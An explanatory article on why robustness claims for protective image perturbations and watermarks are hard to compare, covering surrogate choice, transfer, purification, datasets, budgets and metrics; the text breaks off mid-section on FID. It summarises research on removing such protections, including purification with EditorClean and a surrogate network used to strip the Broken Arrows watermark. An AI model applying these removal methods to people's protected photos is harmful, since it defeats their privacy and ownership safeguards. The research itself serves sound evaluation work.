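# Why robustness claims for image protections and watermarks are hard to compare

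## What does a claim that a protection is robust actually state?

A protective perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes an AI system fail on it while people see little difference. A watermark is a hidden signal in an image that a designated detector can later verify. The owner adds either one before releasing the image. Afterward, a messaging app may compress the image, a website may shrink it, and someone may process it specifically to remove the protection. Researchers call a protection robust if it keeps working after such treatment. The strength of that claim depends on the test conditions, which vary widely between papers.

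### One photo and the schemes that might guard it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective signals in images, follow a single portrait photo after its owner posts it. A recognition service may link the face to a name. A scraper may copy the photo into a training set. A generative model may place the person in scenes that never happened. Once copies circulate, the owner may want to prove where the picture came from. Researchers have built a different family of schemes for each of these moments. (The survey's fifth family, adversarial CAPTCHAs, guards a website's entrance and leaves the photo alone.)

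Face cloaks are meant to protect photos against face recognition. A recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers and matches lists that are close together. A cloak alters the photo so that its list shifts toward some other identity. In *Fawkes* (2020), Shan and colleagues reported 100% protection against the face-recognition models that Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ were then running. They also warned that a later workaround could expose every photo already cloaked.

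Unlearnable examples are meant to spoil training. A model learns by reducing its error on the training images, so Huang and colleagues, in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), added noise that makes this error small in advance, and the model then learns little of the real content. They found that the noise withstood common ways of filtering data. Fu and colleagues, in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), showed that the protection fails under adversarial training, in which a model is trained on copies of its images altered to increase its error, and they designed a new noise to withstand it. The two findings are compatible because the first concerned filtering and the second a change in how the scraper trains.

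Some perturbations are meant to protect images against one of two uses of generative models. In the first, someone gives a photo to an already trained image editor with an instruction such as "let the person wear sunglasses". PhotoGuard is meant to make such an edit come out wrong. In the second, someone fine-tunes a model on a few images until it can produce a particular person or an artist's style on request. Anti-DreamBooth is meant to prevent this for people, and Glaze for artists' styles.

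A watermark supplies evidence after these things happen, but it doesn't prevent them. The largest watermark deployment that its makers have described is Google's SynthID-Image, which had marked over ten billion images and video frames by late 2025.

### How a protector computes a perturbation

The usual recipe is an optimisation problem. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, write it for face editing as

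$$\max_{\eta}\; D\big(\mathcal{M}(x),\, \mathcal{M}(x+\eta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $\eta$ the perturbation, $\mathcal{M}$ the editing model and $D$ a distance between two of its outputs. The protector wants the edit of the protected photo to differ as much as possible from the edit of the clean one, but no pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. In practice, the protector runs the model, computes which direction to change each pixel value to increase $D$, changes them all a little, cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$, and repeats.

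Computing those directions requires access to a model's internals. Protectors seldom have that access to the system that will eventually process the photo, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a stand-in model, and hope that it transfers to the target.

*Proactive Schemes* (Asnani, Yin and Liu, 2026), a survey of such signals across images, text and audio, notes that some schemes limit the change by LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look to a person, instead of by pixel values. Many schemes also average the objective over random crops, compressions and similar operations during the optimisation. This favours a perturbation that survives these operations on average, but one of them can still remove the protection altogether.

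Most current work on generative misuse targets latent diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the standard example. These models fit the general pipeline described in *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which has an encoder, a generator and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent. The generator is a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from latents. It starts from noise, or from a noisy version of a photo's latent, and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

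Fine-tuning means continuing to train such a model on a few new images. One popular method, DreamBooth, ties a person to a rare made-up word. *Location Matters* (2026), which is about protecting faces against this use, tests prompts such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the made-up word, and places the same person "in front of eiffel tower". A perturbation can target the encoder, so that the latent misrepresents the photo, or the denoiser, so that the model learns the wrong thing during fine-tuning. In both cases, the protection depends on a component that the next model may not have.

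### How a detector finds a watermark

*Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) describes the simplest case. The owner adds a faint random pattern to the pixels and keeps a copy of the pattern. To test an image later, the detector measures how strongly the image correlates with that pattern.

Modern schemes replace the fixed pattern with neural networks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one network embeds a signal in a finished picture and a second network detects it. (Other schemes embed the mark while the image is being generated.) Training randomly transforms marked and unmarked images and rewards the two networks for telling them apart, under a limit on visible change. This training again aims for robustness on average. Guaranteeing robustness against the worst modification an attacker could find is harder, and Gowal and colleagues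 call that problem largely unsolved.

The detecting network returns a score, and the owner picks a threshold above which an image counts as marked. A lower threshold catches more marked images but also flags more unmarked ones. A detection rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly reports as marked. Many watermarks also carry a message, such as an identifier for the model that made the image. For these, papers report bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the detector reads correctly, which is about 50% for random guessing.

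### The common form, and seven things it leaves open

All these schemes fit one template, which Zhang and colleagues set out. The owner releases $T(x)$ in place of the image $x$, such that

$$d\big(x, T(x)\big) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad F\big(g(T(x))\big) \ne y .$$

The first condition keeps the picture useful to people by limiting how much it changes, as measured by some distance $d$, to the budget. The second requires the unwanted system $F$ to fail to produce $y$, the output its operator wants, even after $g$, which is anything that happens to the image between release and use. For a cloak, failure is a missed match; for unlearnable examples, it is a trained model that does badly on clean images; for an editing safeguard, it is a spoiled edit. A watermark replaces the second condition with $V(g(T(x))) = 1$, which means that a verifier $V$ must still accept the image after $g$.

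Neither version can hold for every possible $g$. An attacker who paints the image black removes any watermark, and one who recovers the original defeats any perturbation. A usable claim therefore has to name the manipulations it covers. A detector that accepts every image satisfies the verifier's condition, so a watermark claim also needs a false-positive rate and, where someone might want to frame an innocent party, a test of forgery.

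A complete robustness claim specifies at least seven things: the scheme, the budget, the data, the surrogate, the target, the manipulation and the measure of success. Two recent claims serve as examples. One comes from *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), which tests a perturbation method called PDM against fine-tuning. The other is the main detection result for SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark available to outside partners.

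| Part of the claim | Perturbation: *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* | Watermark: Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | PDM | SynthID-O |
| Budget | LPIPS distance from the clean image, at full strength and at a reduced strength that matches rival methods | Extra visible flaws that human raters find in marked images |
| Data | 20 subjects in the main comparison, covering people and artists' styles | 10,000 ImageNet photos at 512×512 pixels |
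| Surrogate | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (the protector's) | None; the owner trains both the embedder and the detector |
| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.5 after fine-tuning; versions 2.1 and XL as tests of transfer | The owner's own detector, set to 0.1% false positives |
| Manipulation | Fine-tuning on the protected copies; purification in a separate study | 30 common transformations at random strength |
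| Success measure | How often a face appears in the outputs, multiplied by how well it matches the person; for art, similarity of style | Share of marked images detected: 99.98% |

The watermark column shows how much a published result can differ from the template. The condition $V(g(T(x))) = 1$ has become an average over 10,000 photos and 30 transformations. When Gowal and colleagues set every transformation to its most severe strength, the average was still 99.72%, but for combinations of transformations it was 98.06%. The budget also comes from different images. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images at 1536×1536 pixels, while the detection test used ordinary photos at a third of that width. Gowal and colleagues used generated images for the raters because creators care about the quality of those images, and photos for the detection test because misinformation is most likely to look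 like a photo. But the two results don't show how visible the mark was on the photos used to test its durability.

In the perturbation column, the surrogate and the first target are the same model, so the main comparison measures protection against a system that the protector could study. Only the runs on versions 2.1 and XL address the case where someone posts a photo and an unknown stranger misuses it. Those runs matter most for deployment, but the headline score leaves them out, and like the purification study, they use only the first 10 subjects of each domain.

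### Uncompared and incomparable results

Two claims that differ in some of the seven parts may become comparable if someone runs further tests. *SPIN* (2026), which presents a protection against editing, uses 500 test images from a collection called Pico-Banana, each with its original prompt and five further instructions. Sun and colleagues tested on the first 100 faces of CelebA-HQ, a standard set of celebrity portraits. Scores from the two collections can't be ranked against each other, but in principle anyone could run both sets of methods on both collections.

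Sun and colleagues compared two older face-editing protections, Anti-Forgery and DF-RAP, on the same faces and against the same editor. They measured how similar edits of protected photos were to edits of clean ones (1 means identical, so a low score means the protection works). Before any processing of the protected photos, DF-RAP scored 0.51 and Anti-Forgery 0.84. After JPEG compression and shrinking to half size, the scores were 0.88 and 0.89, so this change of $g$ removed most of DF-RAP's advantage.

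Other results are hard to compare even when the tests use the same images. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and a rival watermark, WAM, on the same photos with the same added noise. WAM's bit accuracy was 99.94% and SynthID-O's was 98.57%. But WAM's message is only 32 bits long and SynthID-O's is longer, and a longer message is harder to hide at the same visibility. Gowal and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Rerunning the same test would not help unless the messages were made equal or a different measure was used. Results from different families of protection are even harder to compare, because a poor facial likeness can't be converted into a watermark detection rate.

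Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluation in this field is incommensurable in practice because each community uses its own surrogates, datasets and attack suites. Shared test conditions could fix many of these differences, but the different meanings of success are harder to reconcile.

### Why the communities measure differently

Some of this is because watermarking and adversarial machine learning developed separately. Invisible image watermarks date from the 1990s and came out of signal processing. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, developed around problems such as spam filtering. It drew wide attention in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that invisible changes to an image can change a neural network's answer. Quiring and colleagues found that by 2018 researchers in the two fields had unknowingly been inventing similar attacks and defences.

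Their argument was mathematical. An attacker on a classifier $f$ looks for the smallest change $t$ that produces a chosen wrong answer $y^*$, and an attacker on a watermark looks for the smallest change that makes the detector stop accepting a marked image $\tilde{x}$:

$$\min_t d(t)\ \text{ s.t. }\ f(x+t) = y^* \qquad\qquad \min_t d(t)\ \text{ s.t. }\ V(\tilde{x}+t) \ne 1 .$$

If the attacker sees only yes-or-no outputs, attacking a watermark detector and attacking a machine-learning model are the same problem. Quiring and colleagues tested this idea on Broken Arrows, a watermark designed for a public watermark-breaking contest. They trained a neural network to imitate the detector, and changes computed on that network removed the mark from all 250 test images. A watermarking defence that detects suspicious series of queries also hindered attempts to copy a machine-learning model.

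Quiring and colleagues describe the limits of the parallel. Machine learning researchers routinely study a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely. In watermarking, an attacker who holds the original image or the secret pattern can already defeat the scheme, so the strongest attacker worth testing knows how the scheme works but lacks the key. "We tested against a strong attacker" therefore meant different things in the two fields even before protective perturbations were widely studied. Research on those perturbations then split further, into groups that publish in separate venues and, as Zhang and colleagues observe, use inconsistent terminology.

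## How does the choice of surrogate model change the result?

Researchers in this field use "surrogate" in three senses, and "the method works on the surrogate" has a different meaning in each.

In work on protective perturbations, the surrogate model is the protector's stand-in for the target model. It is the easiest model to succeed on, because the perturbation was made for it. Success on the surrogate doesn't show whether the perturbation will work on the model that a stranger uses.

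In work on attacks, a surrogate is a model that the attacker uses in place of a detector or classifier they can't inspect. For example, Quiring and colleagues trained a network to imitate the Broken Arrows detector. An attack that works on the surrogate counts as a success only if it also works on the real detector.

Research on watermarking models, rather than images, gives "surrogate" yet another meaning. A model's owner hides a signal in it so that copies inherit the signal, for instance when a thief trains a new model on the original's outputs. Papers in that field also call the thief's model a surrogate, though "copied model" is clearer. A watermark that works on this model has passed the final test, because the copy is exactly what the owner wants to identify. A reader who applies this meaning to an image protection's result on a surrogate would mistake the easiest possible test for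 the final one.

### The reversed scale of access

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues use them to grade how much access a protector has to the target. A protector with white-box access computes and tests the perturbation on the deployed system itself. One with gray-box access knows a shared component, such as a public network inside the target. One with black-box access has only surrogates, so the claim depends entirely on whether the perturbation transfers to the target.

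In research on defending classifiers, white-box tests are the hardest to pass. An attacker who knows everything about a classifier can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so a classifier that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones. But with image protections, the protector is the one trying to make a model fail. Full access to the model makes that easier, so success is weaker evidence that the protection will work on other models. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat black-box tests, which don't give the protector that access, as the demanding ones for protections. A face cloak, for example, has to work on a commercial recognition service that its user can't inspect.

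White-box testing should make a reader more confident in a classifier's defence but less confident in a photo's protection. "Black-box" can describe any target model the protector didn't use, from a slightly newer version of the open surrogate model to a commercial editor with an entirely different design. Readers therefore also need to know how much the target differs from the surrogate.

### Why perturbations often fail to transfer

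Suppose a protector wants to increase some loss, such as the distance between two edits. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of that loss on the surrogate, which is the direction of pixel changes that raises it fastest, and let $g_t$ be the gradient on the target. If the protector takes a small step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx g_t \cdot \left(\epsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|}\right) = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta ,$$

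where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the step works as well as one computed on the target. If they are perpendicular, it does almost nothing. A colour photo of 512×512 pixels has 786,432 values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. Transfer therefore requires the two models to be sensitive to similar changes. (Real schemes take many steps and limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length, but the reasoning carries over.)

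Two models can be sensitive to the same perturbation because they share components. A perturbation against an encoder, for example, affects every model that uses that encoder. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has a different encoder, different text encoders and a different denoiser from version 1.5, so it has none of the components that a protection made on version 1.5 targets. Many newer editors differ even more because their denoiser is a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. The denoiser in version 1.5 is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again.

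The surrogate's training matters as well as its architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ResNet-50 image classifiers, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network fooled it on every test image but fooled the adversarially trained network on only 0.4%. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

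Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) had already shown in *RobustBlack* how much the choice of surrogate matters when the attacker picks it. They attacked classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photos with a budget of 4/255 (4 steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale). The cleanest comparison uses the GHOST attack, which they ran with two surrogates that had the same architecture but different training. The table gives the share of photos on which the attack succeeded.

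| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 0.53% | 8.16% |

Which surrogate works better depends on how the target was trained. Across all the attacks tested, ordinary surrogates outperformed adversarially trained ones by 35 percentage points on average against the ordinary target, while adversarially trained surrogates did better by about 6 points against adversarially trained targets. Consistent with this, over 1,000 images, the gradients of adversarially trained targets aligned more closely with those of adversarially trained surrogates, even when the architectures differed.

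A low success rate can therefore mean that the target is robust or that the attacker chose the wrong surrogate. The low rate against Swin-L was mostly due to robustness. Even with better surrogates, the highest success rate that Djilani and colleagues report against it was 12.55%.

Djilani and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that models that withstand white-box attacks also withstand black-box ones. The model that ranked second against AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, did worse against several black-box attacks than models ranked far below it. It combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, and they suspect that the ordinary network made the model resemble the attackers' surrogates.

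A result from Wang and colleagues seems to contradict the table. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, a basic attack fooled other ordinary classifiers on 6.2% of images on average. With an adversarially trained Swin-B as surrogate, the same attack reached 78.5%, again against classifiers with ordinary training. But this test allowed a budget of 16/255, four times the table's, and Wang and colleagues warn that changes of this size may damage the picture enough to confuse any classifier. Their test at 4/255 reached 5.6%, which agrees with Djilani and colleagues. So it makes little sense to call a surrogate good or bad without stating the budget.

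### "Purify Once, Edit Freely"

A protector who picks a surrogate has the same problem as these attackers, with one added difficulty. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how well six protections against image editing (PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint) work as the attacker's models become less similar to the protector's surrogate. In the main experiment, they computed all the perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which redraws a masked part of a photo.

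The test set has 42 images, made up of 32 celebrity portraits, five objects and five animals. Each image comes with ten editing instructions and five masks, which makes 2,100 editing tasks. For each task, Zhao and colleagues compared the edit of the protected photo with the edit of the clean one. They report four measures, but PSNR and FID are enough to follow the main result. PSNR expresses pixel-by-pixel similarity in decibels (dB), and FID measures how much the overall statistics of two sets of images differ. A higher PSNR or a lower FID means that the protection had less effect.

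The experiments started with a matched surrogate, where the attacker edits with the same model that the protector used. They then switched the editor to Stable Diffusion 2.0, and after that added purification, which is processing meant to remove a protective signal while keeping the image usable. The main purifier, EditorClean, redraws the whole picture with FLUX.1-fill-dev, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned to remove ordinary random noise from about 2,000 public images, without using protected images or knowledge of how the protections work.

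| Condition | PSNR (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Six protections, edited with version 1.5 (matched) | 13.8–16.0 | 42.6–78.8 |
| Same photos, edited with version 2.0 | 13.9–15.7 | 40.6–68.0 |
| EditorClean first, then version 1.5 | 17.5–19.4 | 19.9–33.9 |
| EditorClean first, then version 2.0 | 17.2–19.1 | 19.2–31.3 |
| Clean photos through EditorClean, then version 1.5 | 19.6 | 19.3 |

Switching from version 1.5 to 2.0 made little difference. FID fell for all six protections, which suggests slightly weaker protection, but PSNR also fell for four of them, which suggests the opposite. Part of the PSNR drop probably comes from the editor, because version 2.0 seems to react more strongly to any small change in its input. Unprotected photos that Zhao and colleagues had compressed as JPEGs also scored lower on version 2.0 (21.57 dB against 22.23). Transfer from version 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore a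 fairly easy test for a protection to pass.

Redrawing the photo with a different model made a large difference. AdvPaint had the strongest effect in the matched test, at 13.83 dB. After EditorClean it measured 19.35 dB, close to the 19.58 dB for clean photos that went through the same process. PhotoGuard kept the most effect, at 17.52 dB, about 2 dB below the clean photos.

The editor in this comparison was still version 1.5, the model that the protector had optimised against. This supports the paper's main point, that poor transfer has different consequences for classifiers and generative models. When a perturbation fails to transfer to another classifier, that classifier gives the right answer, but the picture is unchanged and would still fool the surrogate. When a perturbation fails to mislead a generative model, the model produces a new picture of the same scene with most of the perturbation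 gone, and any editor can then work on it. Poor transfer can therefore destroy a protection as well as weaken it, even by accident, when someone passes a photo through an unrelated editing tool without knowing about the protection.

EditorClean also undid protection against training on the photos. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.5 with DreamBooth on photos of 19 subjects and measured how often the outputs showed the right category of subject. They did so 59% of the time with unprotected photos, 24% with PhotoGuard-protected photos and 61% after EditorClean processed the protected photos. In a style-imitation test with three artists, a classifier recognised the artist's style in 0.7% of outputs when Mist protected the images and 99.3% after purification.

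Perturbations computed on a U-Net might fail on transformers because transformers are better models, rather than because the architectures differ. To check this, Zhao and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist on Step1X-Edit, an editor that is a diffusion transformer. The protections worked there, with FID values of 118 to 126. EditorClean, which uses a different diffusion transformer, reduced those values to between 52 and 57. Two models of the same general type can therefore differ enough for one to erase a perturbation computed on the other.

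It is less certain how much of the effect comes from the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues credit the different architecture for part of EditorClean's lead over GridPure, an older purifier that they describe as relying on the same model family as the target editors. Protected photos reached only 16.1 to 16.6 dB after GridPure. But clean photos also reached only 16.61 dB after GridPure, so the protected photos ended up almost as editable as clean ones given the same treatment. GridPure's low scores reflect the damage it does to every photo, so they aren't evidence that much protection survived. A mismatched model is a very effective way to remove these perturbations, but it isn't the only one. JPEG compression, which involves no second model, raised photos protected with DiffusionGuard from 15.24 to 18.35 dB.

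Zhao and colleagues say they did not try to build the strongest adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the protection under test. Their results measure how much the protections weaken against an attacker who never studied them. An attacker who had studied the protections could also use EditorClean, so the results are a lower limit on what that attacker could achieve.

### Two protections that swap places

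The same experiment includes a small example of how the choice of target can change a ranking. Suppose a photographer compares AdvDM with DiffusionGuard, without purification, to find the stronger protection.

| Protection | PSNR on version 1.5 | PSNR on version 2.0 | FID on version 1.5 | FID on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.09 | 60.42 | 56.13 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.32 | 53.47 | 45.81 |

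A lower PSNR means a more badly spoiled edit. DiffusionGuard's PSNR is 0.46 dB lower than AdvDM's on version 1.5, but AdvDM's is 0.23 dB lower on version 2.0. Two papers that each tested on a different version would therefore recommend different methods, even if they used the same photos, budget and perturbations.

These gaps are small, and the editing runs used a single fixed random seed, so the example is weak evidence about which method is better. AdvDM scores better on FID for both versions. Still, published comparisons often depend on gaps of this size, and they seldom report results for a second version.

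A swap in ranking can also be meaningless. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* reports one in its transfer test on ten people, which uses the face score described earlier (lower means better protection). On version 1.5, ACE (0.224) beat CAAT (0.334). On SDXL, CAAT (0.685) narrowly beat ACE (0.701), but unprotected photos scored 0.662, so neither method gave any protection there.

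### Which models recent papers test on

Researchers in 2026 still use Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, as the protector's surrogate. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* does the same to compare its new method, PDM, with nine earlier protections under the conditions they share. PDM's transfer results look very different when each score is divided by the score for unprotected photos on the same model.

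| Protection | Version 1.5 (surrogate) | Version 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 17% | 17% | 70% |
| PhotoGuard | 42% | 42% | 104% |
| ACE | 55% | 69% | 106% |

On version 2.1, PDM and PhotoGuard kept all of their relative effect. On SDXL, PDM lost most of it and the older methods had none left. Averaging the columns would hide this, because the attacker chooses the model. If $P(E)$ is the strength of a protection against model $E$, what the owner can rely on is

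$$\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} P(E),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of models that the attacker can use. Adding an easy target to a test leaves this minimum where it was, and one hard target can bring it close to zero.

The PDM experiments, which a separate group ran on a different task, also support the claim about erasure. When the attacker first redrew the photos with a FLUX model, PDM's face score rose from 0.070 to 0.373. Unprotected photos that went through the same process scored 0.389.

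*Location Matters* uses version 2.1 as its surrogate and tests transfer to the older version 1.5. The match between generated faces and the real person was 0.07 on the surrogate and 0.03 on version 1.5, so protection worked slightly better on the supposedly harder target. The match rose to 0.26 when the attacker fine-tuned with LoRA, which needs less compute and trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The paper also reports that protection held on SDXL, where the older methods in the PDM comparison failed. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the surrogates and methods differ, but neither can be used to predict the other. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) tests transfer across a larger gap, from version 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer.

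Researchers have reasons to keep testing on old models. Their weights are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment, and a person who wants to abuse a photo can run them at home without a company's content filter. Zhao and colleagues chose version 1.5 because they consider it the most widely used base for editing. A good result on that version is evidence of protection against people who use it.

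A result on Stable Diffusion is poor evidence about the editors that most people now use through an app. Zhao and colleagues gave photos protected on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report that all five edited them about as well as clean photos. Their evidence is example pictures of a kitten and a cartoon, without scores. *MIRAGE* (2026), which proposes a different kind of protection, also reports that perturbations don't carry over from one diffusion model to another, and that even those optimised for transfer were ineffective against commercial editors. Neither paper proves that no perturbation could work on these systems, but given their findings, anyone who extends a Stable Diffusion result to these editors needs to show that it holds there.

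A possible remedy is to compute perturbations on several dissimilar surrogates at once, but this takes a lot of computation for methods that optimise every photo separately. PDM needs training only once, so its developers could include more models without making protection slower for the user. They have not yet tested whether this would help against newer designs.

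## How do datasets, perturbation budgets and metrics change the result?

Two teams that use the same surrogate and target can still rank protections differently if they choose different test images, perturbation budgets or success metrics. Sometimes changing the test images alone reverses the ranking.

### Faces, artworks and objects

In *DLADiff*, Jia, Miao and colleagues (2025) compared their new portrait protection with four older ones on two standard face collections, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. They protected four photos of each of 50 people per collection, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the surrogate. They then fine-tuned the same model on the protected photos with DreamBooth and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person. The table gives that match for the prompt "a photo of sks person" (lower means better protection).

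| Protection | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| DLADiff | 0.096 | 0.263 |
| DisDiff | 0.241 | 0.362 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.425 | 0.318 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.452 | 0.300 |
| Mist | 0.516 | 0.268 |

The four older methods rank in the opposite order on the second dataset. DLADiff ranks first on both, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.145 on the first to 0.005 on the second. With a different prompt, "a dslr portrait of sks person", Mist (0.257) beats DLADiff (0.310) on VGGFace2.

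The unprotected scores are similar, so VGGFace2 isn't simply harder, and something about the photos may interact with each method. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) found that results vary a lot from person to person, which they attribute mostly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training photos. Across 50 people with unprotected photos, the generated images' scores on one quality metric correlated with the training photos' scores on the same metric (r = 0.615).

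Small samples are risky because the result can depend on which people are included. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, the paper on PDM, PhotoGuard reduced the face score to 34% of its unprotected value across all 20 people, but only to 42% among the first ten. If the runs were otherwise the same, the figure for the other ten was about 27%.

The same protection can perform badly on faces and well on paintings. In the same comparison, SDS(-) ranked last of nine older protections on faces, where its score of 0.498 was worse than the 0.443 for unprotected photos. On paintings it ranked third, reducing the similarity to the artist's style from 0.379 to 0.293.

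Success also means something different for objects than for faces. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested a protection on both face collections, on WikiArt paintings and on the DreamBooth set of pets and everyday objects, using different metrics for faces than for everything else. A picture of the wrong dog would still pass the category test that Zhao and colleagues used, because that test only requires the right kind of object, whereas a facial identity test requires the right person.

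### Subjects the model already knows

A generative model may be able to imitate a famous subject before anyone fine-tunes it. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines an imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images from which a model can produce a recognisable version of a person or style. Measuring it directly would mean training many models from scratch, which costs too much. The study therefore estimates how often each person or artist appears in an existing model's training data and compares that with how well the model imitates them. Its examples are celebrities who have between three and 90,000 images in the data. If a model is already past the threshold for someone, perturbing that person's new photos cannot remove the ability.

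A test on famous artists can make a protection look weaker than it would be for an unknown painter, because the model may already know the famous artists' styles. In *Glaze* (2023), artists rated the protection as successful in 94.3% of cases for current artists and 93.3% for historical ones. The paper suggests that the base model may have already learned the historical styles. The prompts also included the artist's name, which lets the model use what it knows more directly than a made-up word such as "sks" would. But the gap between the two groups is only one percentage point, and the test included just four current artists.

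An attack can also look stronger than it is when it is tested on artists whose work the model was trained on. If a purifier destroys much of a painter's detail, the model can fill it in. Glaze's developers criticised the evaluation of IMPRESS, a purifier meant to defeat their tool, partly because IMPRESS performed poorly on contemporary artists. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) therefore used five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was probably rare in the model's training data.

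They also assumed that the imitator has only protected images, but most artists have older, unprotected work online. *Glaze* reports that artists still rated its protection as successful 87.2% of the time when only a quarter of the training images were perturbed.

### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

The budget ε usually limits how far each pixel value may change, but not how many values change by that much. PSNR depends on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes:

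$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} .$$

Perturbations with the same budget ε can have different PSNRs. With a budget of 12/255, a perturbation that changes every value by 12 steps has a PSNR of 26.5 dB, while one that changes only a quarter of the values by 12 steps has a PSNR of 32.6 dB.

Published results also differ in the other direction. Jia and colleagues gave the older protections a budget of 7/255 and report 34.61 dB for Mist and 34.52 dB for Anti-DreamBooth. The PDM comparison allowed 12/255 and reports 34.71 and 34.83 dB, so a budget 70% larger came with slightly smaller average changes. Different photos, step sizes or numbers of steps could be responsible. The pixel scale also matters, because the same budget number allows only half as large a change in code that stores pixel values from −1 to 1 as in code that stores them from 0 to 1. Whatever the cause,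 comparing the two papers by their budgets (ε) would wrongly suggest that the PDM comparison changed its images more on average.

Percentage gains can mislead because metrics use different scales. Devulapally and colleagues summarise their gains as about 8–10% on measures that include PSNR and FID. PSNR is logarithmic, so an 8% rise from 35 dB nearly halves the mean squared error, whereas an 8% change in FID can't be converted into a change in that error.

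PSNR also ignores where a change occurs. DLADiff adds a second perturbation of up to 11/255 to the face, to stop tools that copy a person from a single photo without fine-tuning. To show that this didn't give their method an unfair advantage, Jia and colleagues report a PSNR of 35.06 dB, about the same as for the other methods. But PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so including the background dilutes a change to the face, where people look most.

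LPIPS comes closer to what people notice, because it compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. In the PDM comparison, all nine older methods had a slightly lower PSNR on paintings than on faces, which means more distortion, but a much lower LPIPS, which means the distortion was less visible. PhotoGuard's LPIPS was 0.226 on faces and 0.115 on paintings. Brushwork probably hides noise that would stand out on smooth skin.

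PDM was more visible than most of its rivals at the same ε, so its developers also tested a weaker version, with an LPIPS of 0.191 instead of 0.244. The face score, where lower is better, rose from 0.061 to 0.084. That is still well below the best older result of 0.151, so greater visibility doesn't explain PDM's lead.

Some schemes, including Glaze, set their budget in LPIPS (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*). Glaze's developers asked 1,156 artists whether they would post the altered pictures. More than 92% were willing at an LPIPS budget of 0.05, but only 32.8% were at 0.2, where the change is plainly visible. Artists' ratings of the protection rose only from 93.3% to 96.1% between those two budgets.

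How people judge a perturbation budget depends on what they think they are protecting. A third of the artists were willing to post visibly damaged work, which an image metric could not have predicted. Many explained that having their style stolen would be worse, and more than 80% already put visible watermarks on their work or lowered its resolution before posting it.

The perturbation budget can also change which method performs better, so a ranking at small budgets may not hold at larger ones. The PDM paper compares two ways of steering a perturbation toward a target: matching the target exactly, or only pushing in its direction, as PDM does. On paintings, exact matching had the better (lower) style score at 2/255 (0.397 against 0.428) and was marginally better at 4/255. At 12/255 it was far worse (0.315 against 0.157).

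### Three ways to compute FID

To compute FID, researchers have a network called Inception turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and they summarise each of the two sets by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers. For real images $r$ and generated images $g$,

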